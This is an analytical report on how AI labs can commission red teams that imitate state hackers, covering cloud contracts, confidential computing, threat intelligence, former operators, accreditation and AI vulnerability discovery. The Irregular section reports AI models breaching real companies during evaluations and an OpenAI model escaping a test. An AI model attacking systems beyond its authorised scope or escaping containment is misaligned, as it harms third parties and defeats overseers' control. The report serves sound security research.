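A large customer can get better terms than the standard policy. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gives OpenAI the right to probe and try to break into CoreWeave's own systems. OpenAI must take reasonable care to avoid causing a security incident, and it can't claim compensation for outages its testing causes. It must hand the results to CoreWeave, which owns them as confidential information. The two companies share ownership of the results only for parts built to OpenAI's specifications.

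The contract also forbids OpenAI to reverse-engineer CoreWeave's systems, except for agreed development work. A state that stole a copy of CoreWeave's software could spend months taking it apart to look for flaws, while OpenAI's testers might have to attack it from the outside. The agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever used its right to test.

In a joint test, the lab's red team and the cloud provider's red team could each attack the systems they have permission to attack. The provider's team might start with a laptop stolen from one of the provider's support engineers and try to reach the lab's machines through the control plane. If it succeeded, the lab's team would continue from those machines and look for a dummy copy of the weights. Only a few people at each company would know about the test.

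The riskiest steps need separate equipment. The provider could set aside a few servers with no other customers on them, install its usual hypervisor, and let testers try to get from one virtual machine to another. A crash would then affect only the test. But the isolated servers would not reproduce every mistake in the live control plane. ChaosDB, for example, depended on how a real service connected to the rest of Azure. A small lab may also lack the bargaining power to get a joint test.

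### Confidential computing

A lab can also try to rely less on the provider's layers. In confidential computing, the chips encrypt or isolate a program's memory so that the hypervisor and the provider's staff can't read it. The chips also send the lab's key service a signed statement of which software is running, and the service releases the key to the weights only if nobody has altered that software. The lab has to run the key service somewhere the provider can't control, or an attacker inside the provider could take the key.

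Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth among their top ten priorities for AI security.

The lab can test this protection without attacking its provider. It can buy a server with the same kind of chips, load dummy weights, and give its testers full control of the hypervisor. If they can read the weights, the protection has failed against the attacker it was meant to stop. This is an assumed breach of the hypervisor, which the lab may not attack in the real cloud. The test server won't match the provider's exactly, because large providers use hypervisors and hardware that nobody else can buy.

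An attacker inside the building is a harder problem. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from recent Intel and AMD chips and used them to defeat the checks that protect work on Nvidia accelerators. The attack needs physical access to the server, and chipmakers generally don't promise to protect against that. But a lab can't easily rule out such attacks if it worries about a bribed technician or a government that can compel the provider's help.

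Confidential computing also does not protect against flaws in the lab's own program. The chips release the weights to any software the lab has approved, even if an intruder persuaded an engineer to approve it.

### Building a data centre

If the lab owns the building and the machines, it can authorise tests of almost every layer without putting other cloud customers' data at risk. Its testers can attack the hypervisor, look for cables they could tap and, with the company's permission, try to bribe their way past a guard.

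A lab that runs its own infrastructure also has to do the security work a cloud provider would have done. Google has more than 500 security engineers, according to a company FAQ that is several years old, and some labs employ only that many people in total. A lab that can test all its infrastructure but can't fix the flaws it finds may be less secure than one that rents from Google and has to trust it. Even a rich lab can't authorise attacks on the companies that make its chips, servers and management software.

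Moving the training computers to a new building may also leave copies of the weights elsewhere. Labs often sell access to their models through several large clouds, each of which needs the weights to run the model. A red team could spend a year attacking the lab's new building without testing the place where a state could most easily steal the weights.

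## What private firms and governments know about state hackers

A red team imitating a state's hackers can copy only the methods it knows they use. Testers learn about these methods mostly from security firms, because governments keep much of what they know secret.

### How security firms learn about attacks

Many companies install security software that records which programs run on their laptops and servers and which internet addresses those programs contact. The software's maker can compare records from all its customers. If an intruder uses the same unusual program at a bank in Oslo and a law firm in Chicago, the maker's analysts can connect the two attacks, even if neither victim knows about the other.

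Firms also learn about state hackers from incident response. A company that has been hacked hires investigators, who copy disks and read logs to work out what the intruder did. FireEye's staff did this for their own company in 2020 and uncovered the SolarWinds campaign, which had reached nine US federal agencies. A government may have already known about the campaign and said nothing, but the US government had no obvious reason to leave Russian hackers inside its own agencies.

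Email and cloud providers can also learn about state hackers from their login records. If someone tries one common password on a single account at each of 40 companies, each company sees one failed login, but a provider that serves all 40 can see the pattern.

All these sources depend on the attackers touching a customer's machine or account, so a firm learns little from them about tools the attackers haven't used yet or targets they have only discussed.

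### How governments learn about attacks

An intelligence agency can intercept the traffic between hackers and the servers they use to control their malware, which may reveal victims who don't yet know they have been hacked. It can also break into the hackers' own computers.

Dutch intelligence hacked Cozy Bear, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, according to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, published in January 2018. In the summer of 2014, after weeks of preparation, hackers from the Dutch service AIVD got into the network of a university building next to Red Square in Moscow, where about ten of the group's members usually worked. The Dutch also gained access to a security camera covering the entrance to the group's room. They compared pictures of the visitors with those of known Russian spies and concluded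 that the SVR led the group.

That November, the Dutch saw the group preparing to attack the US State Department and warned the NSA. The Russians still got into the department's unclassified network. For 24 hours they kept trying to reach their malware through their control servers. The Americans kept cutting them off because the Dutch had told them where the servers were. Before the Americans expelled them, the Russians sent an email that tricked a White House employee into giving away his login.

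A security firm would have committed a crime by breaking into the Moscow network. Even the Dutch kept their access for only one to two and a half years, so they had probably lost it about two years before the SolarWinds intrusion began in January 2019. The story relies on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to comment, and the Dutch interior minister declined to address the report, according to AP.

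### Whether the large platforms see more

The largest technology companies may now see some campaigns more clearly than any intelligence agency does. Microsoft and Google run email and servers for many of the organisations that states spy on, and they can examine attacks on thousands of customers without breaking into anything. American agencies can't freely monitor the networks of American companies. Gekker and colleagues list large enterprises alongside government agencies as organisations that see attacks and techniques most researchers never see.

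This is plausible for attacks on a platform's own accounts, but outsiders can't check it because neither the companies nor the agencies publish everything they see. A company may also have the relevant records without noticing the attack. In the Storm-0558 case, the intruders were in Microsoft's email service, but the State Department spotted them before Microsoft did. A platform also would not normally see the planning that the Dutch watched in Moscow.

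### The i-Soon files

Researchers can rarely check their work against hackers' own records. In February 2024, someone anonymously posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Chinese company of about 70 people that worked for police, intelligence and military clients. The files included chat logs, contracts and product manuals. Private analysts and Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, could study the same evidence, and the BfV presented its evaluation in four reports.

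The files supported some earlier research. According to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), an outside researcher matched an internet address in them to a 2019 report from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, on attacks against Tibetans' phones. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, concluded with moderate confidence that hackers at i-Soon had taken part in a supply-chain attack on the software company Comm100.

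But analysts had been wrong about how some of the hackers were organised. They had considered three groups separate because their methods differed so much. One stole passwords through phishing, another attacked phones, and the third broke into networks. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) found that all three were probably teams within i-SOON. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence firm, had tracked some of these groups itself, so it was partly judging its own work.

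This kind of mistake could make a test too easy. A red team imitating the phishing group in 2022 might have stopped after stealing a few passwords, because the published research described little else. The real hackers could have given those passwords to colleagues who specialised in breaking into networks.

The files also contained details that an outside investigator would struggle to discover. i-Soon relied mostly on crude phishing and apparently did not develop its own exploits, according to HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*. Its automated attack platform seemed to be built on open-source tools that ordinary testers use. In one chat, staff discussed how China's Ministry of Public Security gave certain provinces flaws from a hacking competition. The provinces received only proofs of concept, and i-Soon's staff decided to wait for someone else to turn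 them into reliable exploits. The company's main difficulty was processing all the data it stole.

HarfangLab, a French security firm, found no sign that anyone had altered the files but could not rule it out. It also warned that the sales documents might exaggerate. i-Soon was a small contractor among many, so its crude methods are weak evidence about what the Chinese government's own hackers can do.

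### What firms choose to publish

Security firms publish only some of what they find. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018 for *A tale of two cybers*. Security firms wrote 629, and independent research centres the other 71. Only 82 of the firms' reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and those attacks were the main subject of only 22.

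Maschmeyer and colleagues infer that firms publish the cases that will help sell their services. Public reports largely advertise the firms' protection services and the fuller reports that only paying customers receive. A case is therefore more likely to be published if it involves an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a feared attacker. A researcher at one firm told Maschmeyer and colleagues that a public report needs something unique, such as a zero-day.

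One example is a group called Tropic Trooper. A 2018 report by the security company Trend Micro described its targets as government, healthcare, transport and technology organisations. The technical appendix listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews", but the report did not discuss what this suggested about the group's targets.

The 13% figure alone can't show that firms neglect civil society, because nobody knows what share of all attacks target it. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish why firms left cases out, and that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three of the paper's case studies. Still, the firms' commercial incentives are clear, and the Tropic Trooper report fits the explanation.

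Security firms write for rich customers such as AI labs, so their selective reporting probably hurts a lab less than it hurts a Tibetan charity. But the lab's testers may still get a distorted picture of how state hackers work, because the firms never see the quietest operations and have little reason to publish the dullest ones.

The firms' reports also cover some states more than others. When the firms attributed attacks on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. A French lab worried about American spying would find much less in these reports for its red team to copy.

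### From an intrusion to a test

Testers often use ATT&CK, a free catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, to turn published research into a plan. It lists the goals an intruder may have at each stage, such as initial access, and techniques for achieving them, such as phishing. It also has pages on known groups, which list the techniques that public reports attribute to each. In adversary emulation, a red team chooses a group and carries out its known techniques in a realistic order to show the client which ones its defenders notice.

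A technique's name leaves out much of what made an attack work. The Russian group Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by password spraying, a technique listed in ATT&CK. A red team that knew only the name might try thousands of accounts in an hour and set off an alarm, whereas the Russians deliberately made only a few guesses. A good tester would read Microsoft's full report and copy this restraint, but even the report can't show what the Russians would have tried next if every guess had failed.

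The method is also old by the time anyone tests it. Suppose the attackers use a new method on the day they break in. For the time to detection, the table uses Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage and the 393-day average for the Brickstorm campaign. For each later step, it uses an assumed 90 days.

| Step | What drops out | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in to detection | Operations nobody notices | 122 or 393 |
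| From detection to public report | Cases the victim keeps private or the firm finds dull | 90 |
| From report to catalogue | Timing, restraint, and reasons for choosing a method | 90 |
| From catalogue to test | Steps that are illegal, too slow or too expensive | 90 |
| Total | | 392 or 663 |

The red team would be copying a method that was 13 or 22 months old. Some testers are further behind. DSIT's 2025 study gave examples of changes in attackers' behaviour that had affected red teams' services, and the most recent was the SolarWinds breach of 2020.

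An old method may still be worth testing. Recorded Future believes i-Soon very likely sold ShadowPad, a backdoor that had circulated among Chinese state groups since at least 2015. A technique such as logging in with stolen passwords can work for years, whereas a copied control server address soon becomes useless because defenders can block a known server in minutes.

A red team whose firm also does incident response can use a new method before anyone publishes it, as long as the victim's contract allows this. The research behind a CBEST or TIBER-EU test also gives testers more to copy than the names of techniques, but it can't cover a method that nobody has discovered.

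ATT&CK grew out of attacks on ordinary computer networks, which is a further problem for AI labs. Gekker and colleagues recommend extending it to cover attacks on model weights, training systems and the systems that run models. Until MITRE or others do this, a lab's testers have to work out more of an attack's final steps themselves.

### What governments share with AI labs

Governments could tell labs about methods that security firms haven't seen, but according to Gekker and colleagues, labs have limited access to classified threat intelligence. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. Finance, water and other industries already have such centres, where companies and government agencies exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the Department of Homeland Security,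 the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office responsible for the AI centre.

The AI-ISAC was still in development seven months later, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A CISA official said the government did not want to duplicate what private companies might already have. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, had made a similar point in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, although it also had an interest in keeping the work.

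A 2026 executive order also proposed an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) called the idea "distinctly misplaced", arguing that government-run clearinghouses had failed to give companies timely information they could act on. A warning that arrives six months late does little for defenders who need to block an attack immediately, but it may still help a red team plan a test.

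Labs have made firmer arrangements with one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. This can include likely attackers and how they might get in. By February 2026 the forum had put rules for the exchange into practice, according to its *Progress Update*. The exchange could help one lab's testers copy an attack on another lab, but only if the victim noticed the attack.

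Intelligence agencies have reasons to be careful about sharing what they know. If the Dutch had told a company which server Cozy Bear would use next week, and the company had blocked it early, the Russians might have guessed that someone was watching them. According to de Volkskrant, the Dutch services became much more cautious about sharing after American officials told journalists that a "western ally" had helped against the Russians.

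Labs also need staff who are cleared to read classified reports. Gekker and colleagues argue that labs need better staff vetting systems before they can use such intelligence. Hired testers would need clearance too, or labs would have to withhold the most useful details from the people planning the simulated attack.

An agency could get around some of this by recommending where an assumed breach should start, such as a particular remote-access gateway, without explaining how the state breaks into it.

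Gekker and colleagues also propose that government cybersecurity agencies test labs' defences themselves, with the labs' agreement. An agency's team could use methods that no security firm has seen. It might have to leave some of those methods out of its report to protect the agency's tools, so the lab would know it had a weakness but not exactly what to fix.

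## Former state operators and accredited testers

A lab that can't persuade an intelligence agency to test its defences can still hire people who used to work for one. Some testing firms advertise that their staff came from the NSA, GCHQ or Unit 8200. Others point to accreditation, meaning an outside body has examined the firm and its testers. Buyers rely on these signals because they rarely see a firm's attacks first-hand before hiring it.

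### What an operator leaves behind

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, argues that running an effective one takes people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. A red team that hires a former state operator gains one of those people, but not the exploits, tools, infrastructure or organisation.

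Many of the people on Smeets's list never access the target's network themselves. Some search for flaws, write tools or run the operation, but others register false accounts, choose targets, translate, give legal advice, or predict how the target's staff will react. Smeets adds that Stuxnet relied on a Dutch mole who posed as a mechanic. Someone with "Former Unit 8200" on their CV could therefore have spent five years breaking into foreign networks or two years translating phone calls.

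The table applies Smeets's five categories to an operator who joins a testing firm, which he does not discuss himself.

| Part of a cyber force | What a former operator can bring | What stays with the state | What can partly replace it in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Her own skill and judgement | Hundreds of colleagues in other professions | Facts about the lab's staff and systems, from the lab |
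| Exploits | The ability to find flaws and exploit them | The stockpile | An assumed breach |
| Tools | A sense of what good tools do | The agency's implants and their source code | Commercial tools, or new ones if the firm has time to write them |
| Infrastructure | Experience of building it | Databases of targets, practice networks, access built up over decades | Rented servers and a copy of the lab's network |
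| Organisation | Habits of planning and review | Legal authority and years of steady funding | A contract, for a few months |

The infrastructure for a single campaign can be fairly cheap. Smeets reports that Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to attack people involved in the 2016 American election, about a sixth of the $600,000 assumed earlier for a twelve-week red team. Years of preparation are harder to buy. GCHQ, for example, keeps a database of the computers that engineers and administrators use in network operation centres around the world. A lab can give its testers a list of its own engineers, but not of those at every phone company a state might go through.

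States also build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to train staff and test their tools. A lab could give its testers an advantage here by lending them an exact copy of its machines, since a state has to guess how those machines are set up.

Some of what a former operator knows is no use to her new employer because it is secret. American law forbids former NSA staff to reveal classified methods, and Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for former intelligence staff to disclose without permission what they learned in the job. Suppose a former operator knows that her old agency could break into her client's remote-access gateway. She can't tell the client or demonstrate the attack. Even if she found the flaw again through ordinary research, she might struggle to prove that she hadn't relied on what she already knew. She might therefore leave the gateway alone, and the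 test would miss an attack that a state could carry out.

A former state operator can still use her general skills, because they aren't secret. She can judge which actions will set off an alarm, and she may be more willing than other testers to do nothing for a week. But her knowledge of particular methods becomes more outdated every year, and she can't ask her old colleagues for updates.

### Project Raven

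Former American operatives in the United Arab Emirates showed what such people can do when somebody replaces most of the resources they had in government. From about 2009, an American company trained and supported an Emirati government agency's hackers under export licences from the US State Department. Many of the staff on one of its contracts, code-named Raven, had worked in American intelligence.

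In late 2015 and early 2016 the Emirati government moved the work to a local company, which The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* identifies as DarkMatter. According to a statement of facts that the US Department of Justice (2021) agreed with three of the American team's managers, the company lacked the experience to carry out hacking operations until it hired the team's managers. It offered them more pay and a larger budget, and they continued to work in the same building at the same terminals.

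In May 2016 the team paid an American firm about $750,000 for an exploit that could break into an iPhone without any action by its owner. The exploit was not ready for spying because it triggered a notification the victim could see, collected no data, and might have been traceable by the victim to the sender. The team modified it and added implants, a control panel and anonymous routes for the stolen data to create a system they called Karma.

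A software update made Karma less effective after about four months. In October the team bought a package with a more advanced exploit for over $1.3 million and built Karma 2. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* reports that Karma 2 succeeded in 90 to 95% of deployments until another update in about August 2017 made it much less effective. The two purchases cost a little over $2 million, and the team used the systems in thousands of operations. If there were 2,000 operations, the exploits cost about $1,000 per operation.

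The Emirati state supplied money and chose or approved targets but, as far as the agreement shows, didn't supply any of these exploits. Private American firms sold them to whoever the state paid to buy them. This is somewhat worrying for an AI lab, because a state without a long history of hacking can buy much of what it lacks. But money alone wasn't enough, because the company also had to hire people who knew how to use the exploits.

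The Emirates could protect the team at home, but the managers were still subject to American law. Their former employer had warned them that they would need a new export licence, but they never applied for one. In 2021 three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay penalties of $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 and accepted a lifetime ban on American security clearances. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges and agreed to drop them after three years if the men kept to the terms.

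The case is weaker evidence about what former operators can do without a state customer, because these managers had one both before and after the move. They also took over an operation that the American company had been running for years. Karma broke into phones. The team also attacked companies and governments, but the agreement doesn't describe how well those targets defended themselves. Nothing in it suggests that the team could read traffic from undersea cables or order an email provider to hand over messages.

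A lab can imitate Karma by giving its testers control of a phone. But the team in the Emirates also hacked the relatives, employees and associates of its main targets, and no lab can authorise testers to do that. The team also opened hundreds of accounts with American companies under false or stolen identities, and a testing firm that did the same would risk prosecution.

The case also shows how loosely people describe job histories. The Record called all three men former NSA employees. According to the agreement, Gericke had served in the military and held a security clearance but had never worked in the American intelligence community.

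### Irregular

The Israeli company Irregular sells this kind of security expertise to AI labs. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government have all used its work.

Irregular says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that it combines AI research with "nation-state cyber security expertise". It describes its team there as AI scientists, research managers, champion debaters, and cyber and national security experts who have found vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, but it does not name an agency or unit. "Nation-state expertise" could mean that its staff hacked for a government, defended one, or studied how governments hack. A lab about to hire the firm can ask which, and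 may get details that are not available to the public.

Much of Irregular's published work measures how well AI models can hack when placed in a simulated network. Testing whether outsiders can break into an AI lab is a different task, although the same people may be good at both.

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of these simulations had reached real companies. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access and found three incidents connected with Irregular's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). According to CTech's *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents put Israeli AI security startup Irregular at center*, somebody had given a fictional target the same name as a real internet domain and accidentally left the simulation connected to the internet. The model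 mistook the real website for part of the exercise and attacked it.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found weak passwords and other openings, and obtained credentials and database information from a real organisation. In another, a malicious software package was online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). One of those systems was a security company's malware scanner, which let Claude obtain and use that company's credentials. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise. None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions.

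OpenAI later disclosed that one of its models had also reached a real website from the same environment. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had announced on 21 July, in which its models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape from a test. In Irregular's environment the connection was already open, so no model needed to escape.

These evaluations were not attempts to break into Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The incidents therefore show nothing about how well either lab protects its weights, and very little about whether Irregular's staff could steal them.

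The incidents are better evidence about how carefully the firm and the labs controlled their tests. A red team has to know at all times which systems belong to the client and what its own tools are doing, and the people running these evaluations lost track of both. Anthropic found the incidents by reading old transcripts, which suggests that nobody's monitoring caught the mistake as it happened. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents.

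It is hard to say how much Irregular is to blame. Anthropic called the incidents a failure of the systems around the model, and OpenAI did not blame the firm, but both labs use Irregular as an evaluator and have reasons to stay on good terms with it. The firm's error rate is also hard to infer from three incidents in 141,006 runs, since one wrong setting could have affected many runs or hardly any. CTech reported that the technical faults had been fixed. A lab that wants the firm to attack its live systems could reasonably ask who now checks the boundary of each test and who can stop one overnight.

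### What accreditation examines

CREST is a non-profit body, founded in Britain about twenty years ago, that accredits testing firms and sets exams for individual testers. Member firms sign up to a code of conduct. The exams last hours and include hands-on tasks on a practice network.

CHECK is the National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for firms that test public bodies and critical infrastructure. The centre accepts exams from CREST and another provider, The Cyber Scheme. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, team leaders have also needed a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council since March 2025, and other team members have needed one since March 2026.

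The main requirements come from NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the details on joining from The Cyber Scheme, and the details on renewal from CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*.

| What the scheme covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Firm | Certified basic security on any system that holds customers' data; two recent test reports by a proposed team leader when it applies; named people responsible for the service |
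| Team leader | Title at "Principal" level; exam in web applications or infrastructure; security clearance; permanent job at the firm |
| Team member | Title at "Practitioner" level; exam; security clearance |
| Renewal | Recognised exams every three years; 75 hours of training over three years |
| Each test | An agreed scope; a search for all obvious vulnerabilities within it; a report that the NCSC can inspect |

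The sources disagree about whether testers must hold a valid exam certificate for as long as they hold the title. CREST says they must. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, wrote that a certificate may expire during the title's three years if it was valid when the tester applied. He works for a testing firm and acknowledged that the rules were still unclear. A buyer can avoid the problem by asking each tester for the date of their last exam.

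CHECK gives a buyer some protection. The vetting makes it less likely that a tester is a criminal, and the NCSC can review the firm's reports. Cradduck says these reviews have become more frequent and more detailed, partly because the NCSC had found too many reports that just reproduced the output of scanning tools. A team leader whose reports fall short can lose CHECK status.

But the scheme was not designed to find firms that could match a state. The Cyber Scheme describes the required exams as a test of "a basic grounding in the discipline". Under the standard, testers should try to defeat monitoring and move between networks where the scope allows it. They should also stay in contact with the customer, so that both sides know which tests are happening, and check with the customer before using a new tool. These rules are sensible for a penetration test, but a red team that followed them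 literally would have to warn the customer about attacks that were meant to be a surprise.

Clearance can exclude people a lab might want. It normally requires several years of residence in Britain, so a former operator from Israel's Unit 8200 who has just moved to London might not be allowed on a CHECK team, even if they were the best hacker in the firm.

CBEST, the scheme for simulated attacks on British banks, has stricter requirements. The Bank of England has required testing firms to hold a separate accreditation for simulated attacks, and the people who lead a test to hold CREST's certificates for simulated-attack managers and specialists. These qualifications are closer to what a lab needs, because they concern planning an attack on live systems without damaging them. But an exam can't reproduce a year of waiting inside a network, or show how a candidate would use an exploit the examiners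 don't have.

Some good testers may also avoid the exams. Testers told DSIT that regulated work was short of qualified people because many professionals dislike repeating certificates that last only two or three years. The testers thought certification was good overall, but some doubted the quality of the many new courses.

### The leaked exam notes

In August 2020, files carrying the name of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some contained material from CREST's exams. An investigator found 25 of the about 400 files worrying, according to *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021). The files included "brain dumps", which candidates had written from memory after an exam.

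Muncaster wrote that NCC employees had posted the files, but PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reported that nobody had established who did it. The investigation took a year. CREST concluded that some NCC employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held NCC "vicariously responsible" for them. It imposed new security and process requirements on the firm but did not expel it.

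NCC Group (2021) accepted these and emphasised that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. In May 2021 CREST announced that it would keep the investigator's full report confidential because people had given him information in confidence, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), a repost of an article in The Register. CREST published its own statement and report that August. Promising confidentiality may have been the only way to get 22 people to talk to the investigator, but it prevents anyone else from checking how hard he looked for candidates who had benefited.

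CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate". The investigator had no earlier connection with CREST, NCC or the security industry, and the chair of CREST's British branch, who was also a director at NCC, took no part. Glover added that all members pay the same fee, so a large firm has no extra financial influence. But the people on the panel that decided what to do about NCC came from other member firms, and even with equal fees, they may have wanted to protect the exams their own staff had taken or to see a competitor punished.

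The affair probably has little effect on testers' current certificates. The notes were at least six years old when they appeared, CREST updated the exams, and a tester who passed in 2014 has had to take more exams since. CREST also gave its members clearer guidance and now asks them to make declarations about their training material. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry, unlike other professions, had no way to hold testers, firms or certification bodies to account for bad behavior.

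### What buyers can tell

Accreditation does not seem to separate excellent firms from ordinary ones clearly enough to make choosing easy. The testers who told DSIT that clients often choose badly said government agencies found it especially hard to tell firms apart. One of them said the people who choose between bids "don't necessarily know what good looks like". The testers may have been partly complaining about contracts they had lost to cheaper rivals. But their comments about government agencies still matter, because public bodies are the customers CHECK was created for.

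Accreditation may not help a buyer much in finding an excellent red team. Suppose 10 of 100 testing firms could carry out an excellent red-team exercise, and all 10 are accredited, along with 60 of the other 90. A buyer who picks an accredited firm at random has a one in seven chance of getting an excellent one, compared with one in ten when picking from all 100. Accreditation is much more useful for avoiding the worst firms, if most of those are among the 30 without it.

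The firms also make comparison difficult. Eleven of DSIT's 18 interviewees mentioned private methods or tools that firms use to compete and don't disclose. A few mentioned firms that win red-team contracts without having the skills and then pay a smaller specialist to do the work. A lab that chooses a firm because it employs a former NSA operator may therefore have its network tested by someone else, unless the contract names her.

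Accreditation shows that a firm meets a minimum standard. Its testers have passed an exam, the firm has agreed to rules of conduct, and under CHECK the government has also vetted the staff. The staff's work history can also show that some of them have seen how a state plans an operation and know how to avoid detection. It doesn't show that the firm can match their old agency, because most of what made the agency dangerous stayed there.

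A lab can get better evidence from a short trial than from testers' state experience or accreditation, because the trial measures the skill of the people a firm actually sends. The lab could build a copy of part of its network, hide twenty weaknesses in it, and count how many the firm finds in two weeks and how many alarms it sets off.

It could also let two firms attack the same copy separately and compare their results. Suppose the first firm finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second firm found half of the first firm's flaws, so its 15 may be about half of the total, which would then be 30. Together the firms found 25, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the firms search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams learned the work in the same unit, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the number left could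 be much higher than five. A lab that already employs a firm full of former NSA staff may learn more from a second team with a different background.

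## Whether AI-driven vulnerability discovery narrows the gap

Testing firms can now use AI models in their red teams. If a model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits for a few thousand dollars, commercial red teams gain a capability that only states could routinely afford. This narrows the gap only if the models succeed against the products a lab uses and testing firms can get access to those models.

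### What testers thought in early 2025

The security teams that spoke to DSIT's researchers in early 2025 were "deeply sceptical" of AI. Many rarely used it for more than basic tasks because they didn't trust the results. They also worried about cost and about sending clients' data to public models. They expected AI to become useful for vulnerability research once firms could host and adapt their own models. According to DSIT's study, there was also little published research on attacking Linux, macOS and phones for models to learn from.

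These views were reasonable at the time, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had not yet seen a model complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

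*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the same live network, which had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a university's computer science department. An agent is a model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. The professionals each received $2,000 and a student-level account, and the comparison covered up to ten hours of work. The researchers scored every finding for severity and technical difficulty.

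They also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among several agents and checks findings before submitting them. They ran two versions of it.

| Contestant | Place among 15 | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | About $60 (average US wage) |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 of 11 | $18 |

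The version that beat nine of the ten professionals therefore cost about as much per hour as a professional's wage, and the cheaper version beat only five. Both still cost far less than hiring a testing firm at $250 an hour, the hourly equivalent of the $2,000 a day assumed earlier.

ARTEMIS also made more false reports. Seven of its 22 submissions were wrong, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, and in one of them it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open it, so a team with both would have found more than either alone.

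The trial was a penetration test and did not measure the ability to avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Because only ten professionals took part, the exact rankings also depend partly on who happened to sign up.

### Mythos Preview

The models in that trial were much weaker than those that followed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos Preview turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

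An AI model's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. For comparison, Ablon and Bogart put the labour cost of a typical exploit at $30,000 before AI. The search produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw, but that flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, which doesn't help in stealing weights. The model also found a flaw in a program that separates virtual machines but could not turn it into a working exploit. A red team that pays for a search may therefore end up with flaws it can't use.

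Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in impressive results. Outsiders could check few of these results at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. But Anthropic hired outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. This is good evidence that most of the flaws were real, but weaker evidence about how many could get an attacker into a well-defended company.

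### AISI's simulated networks

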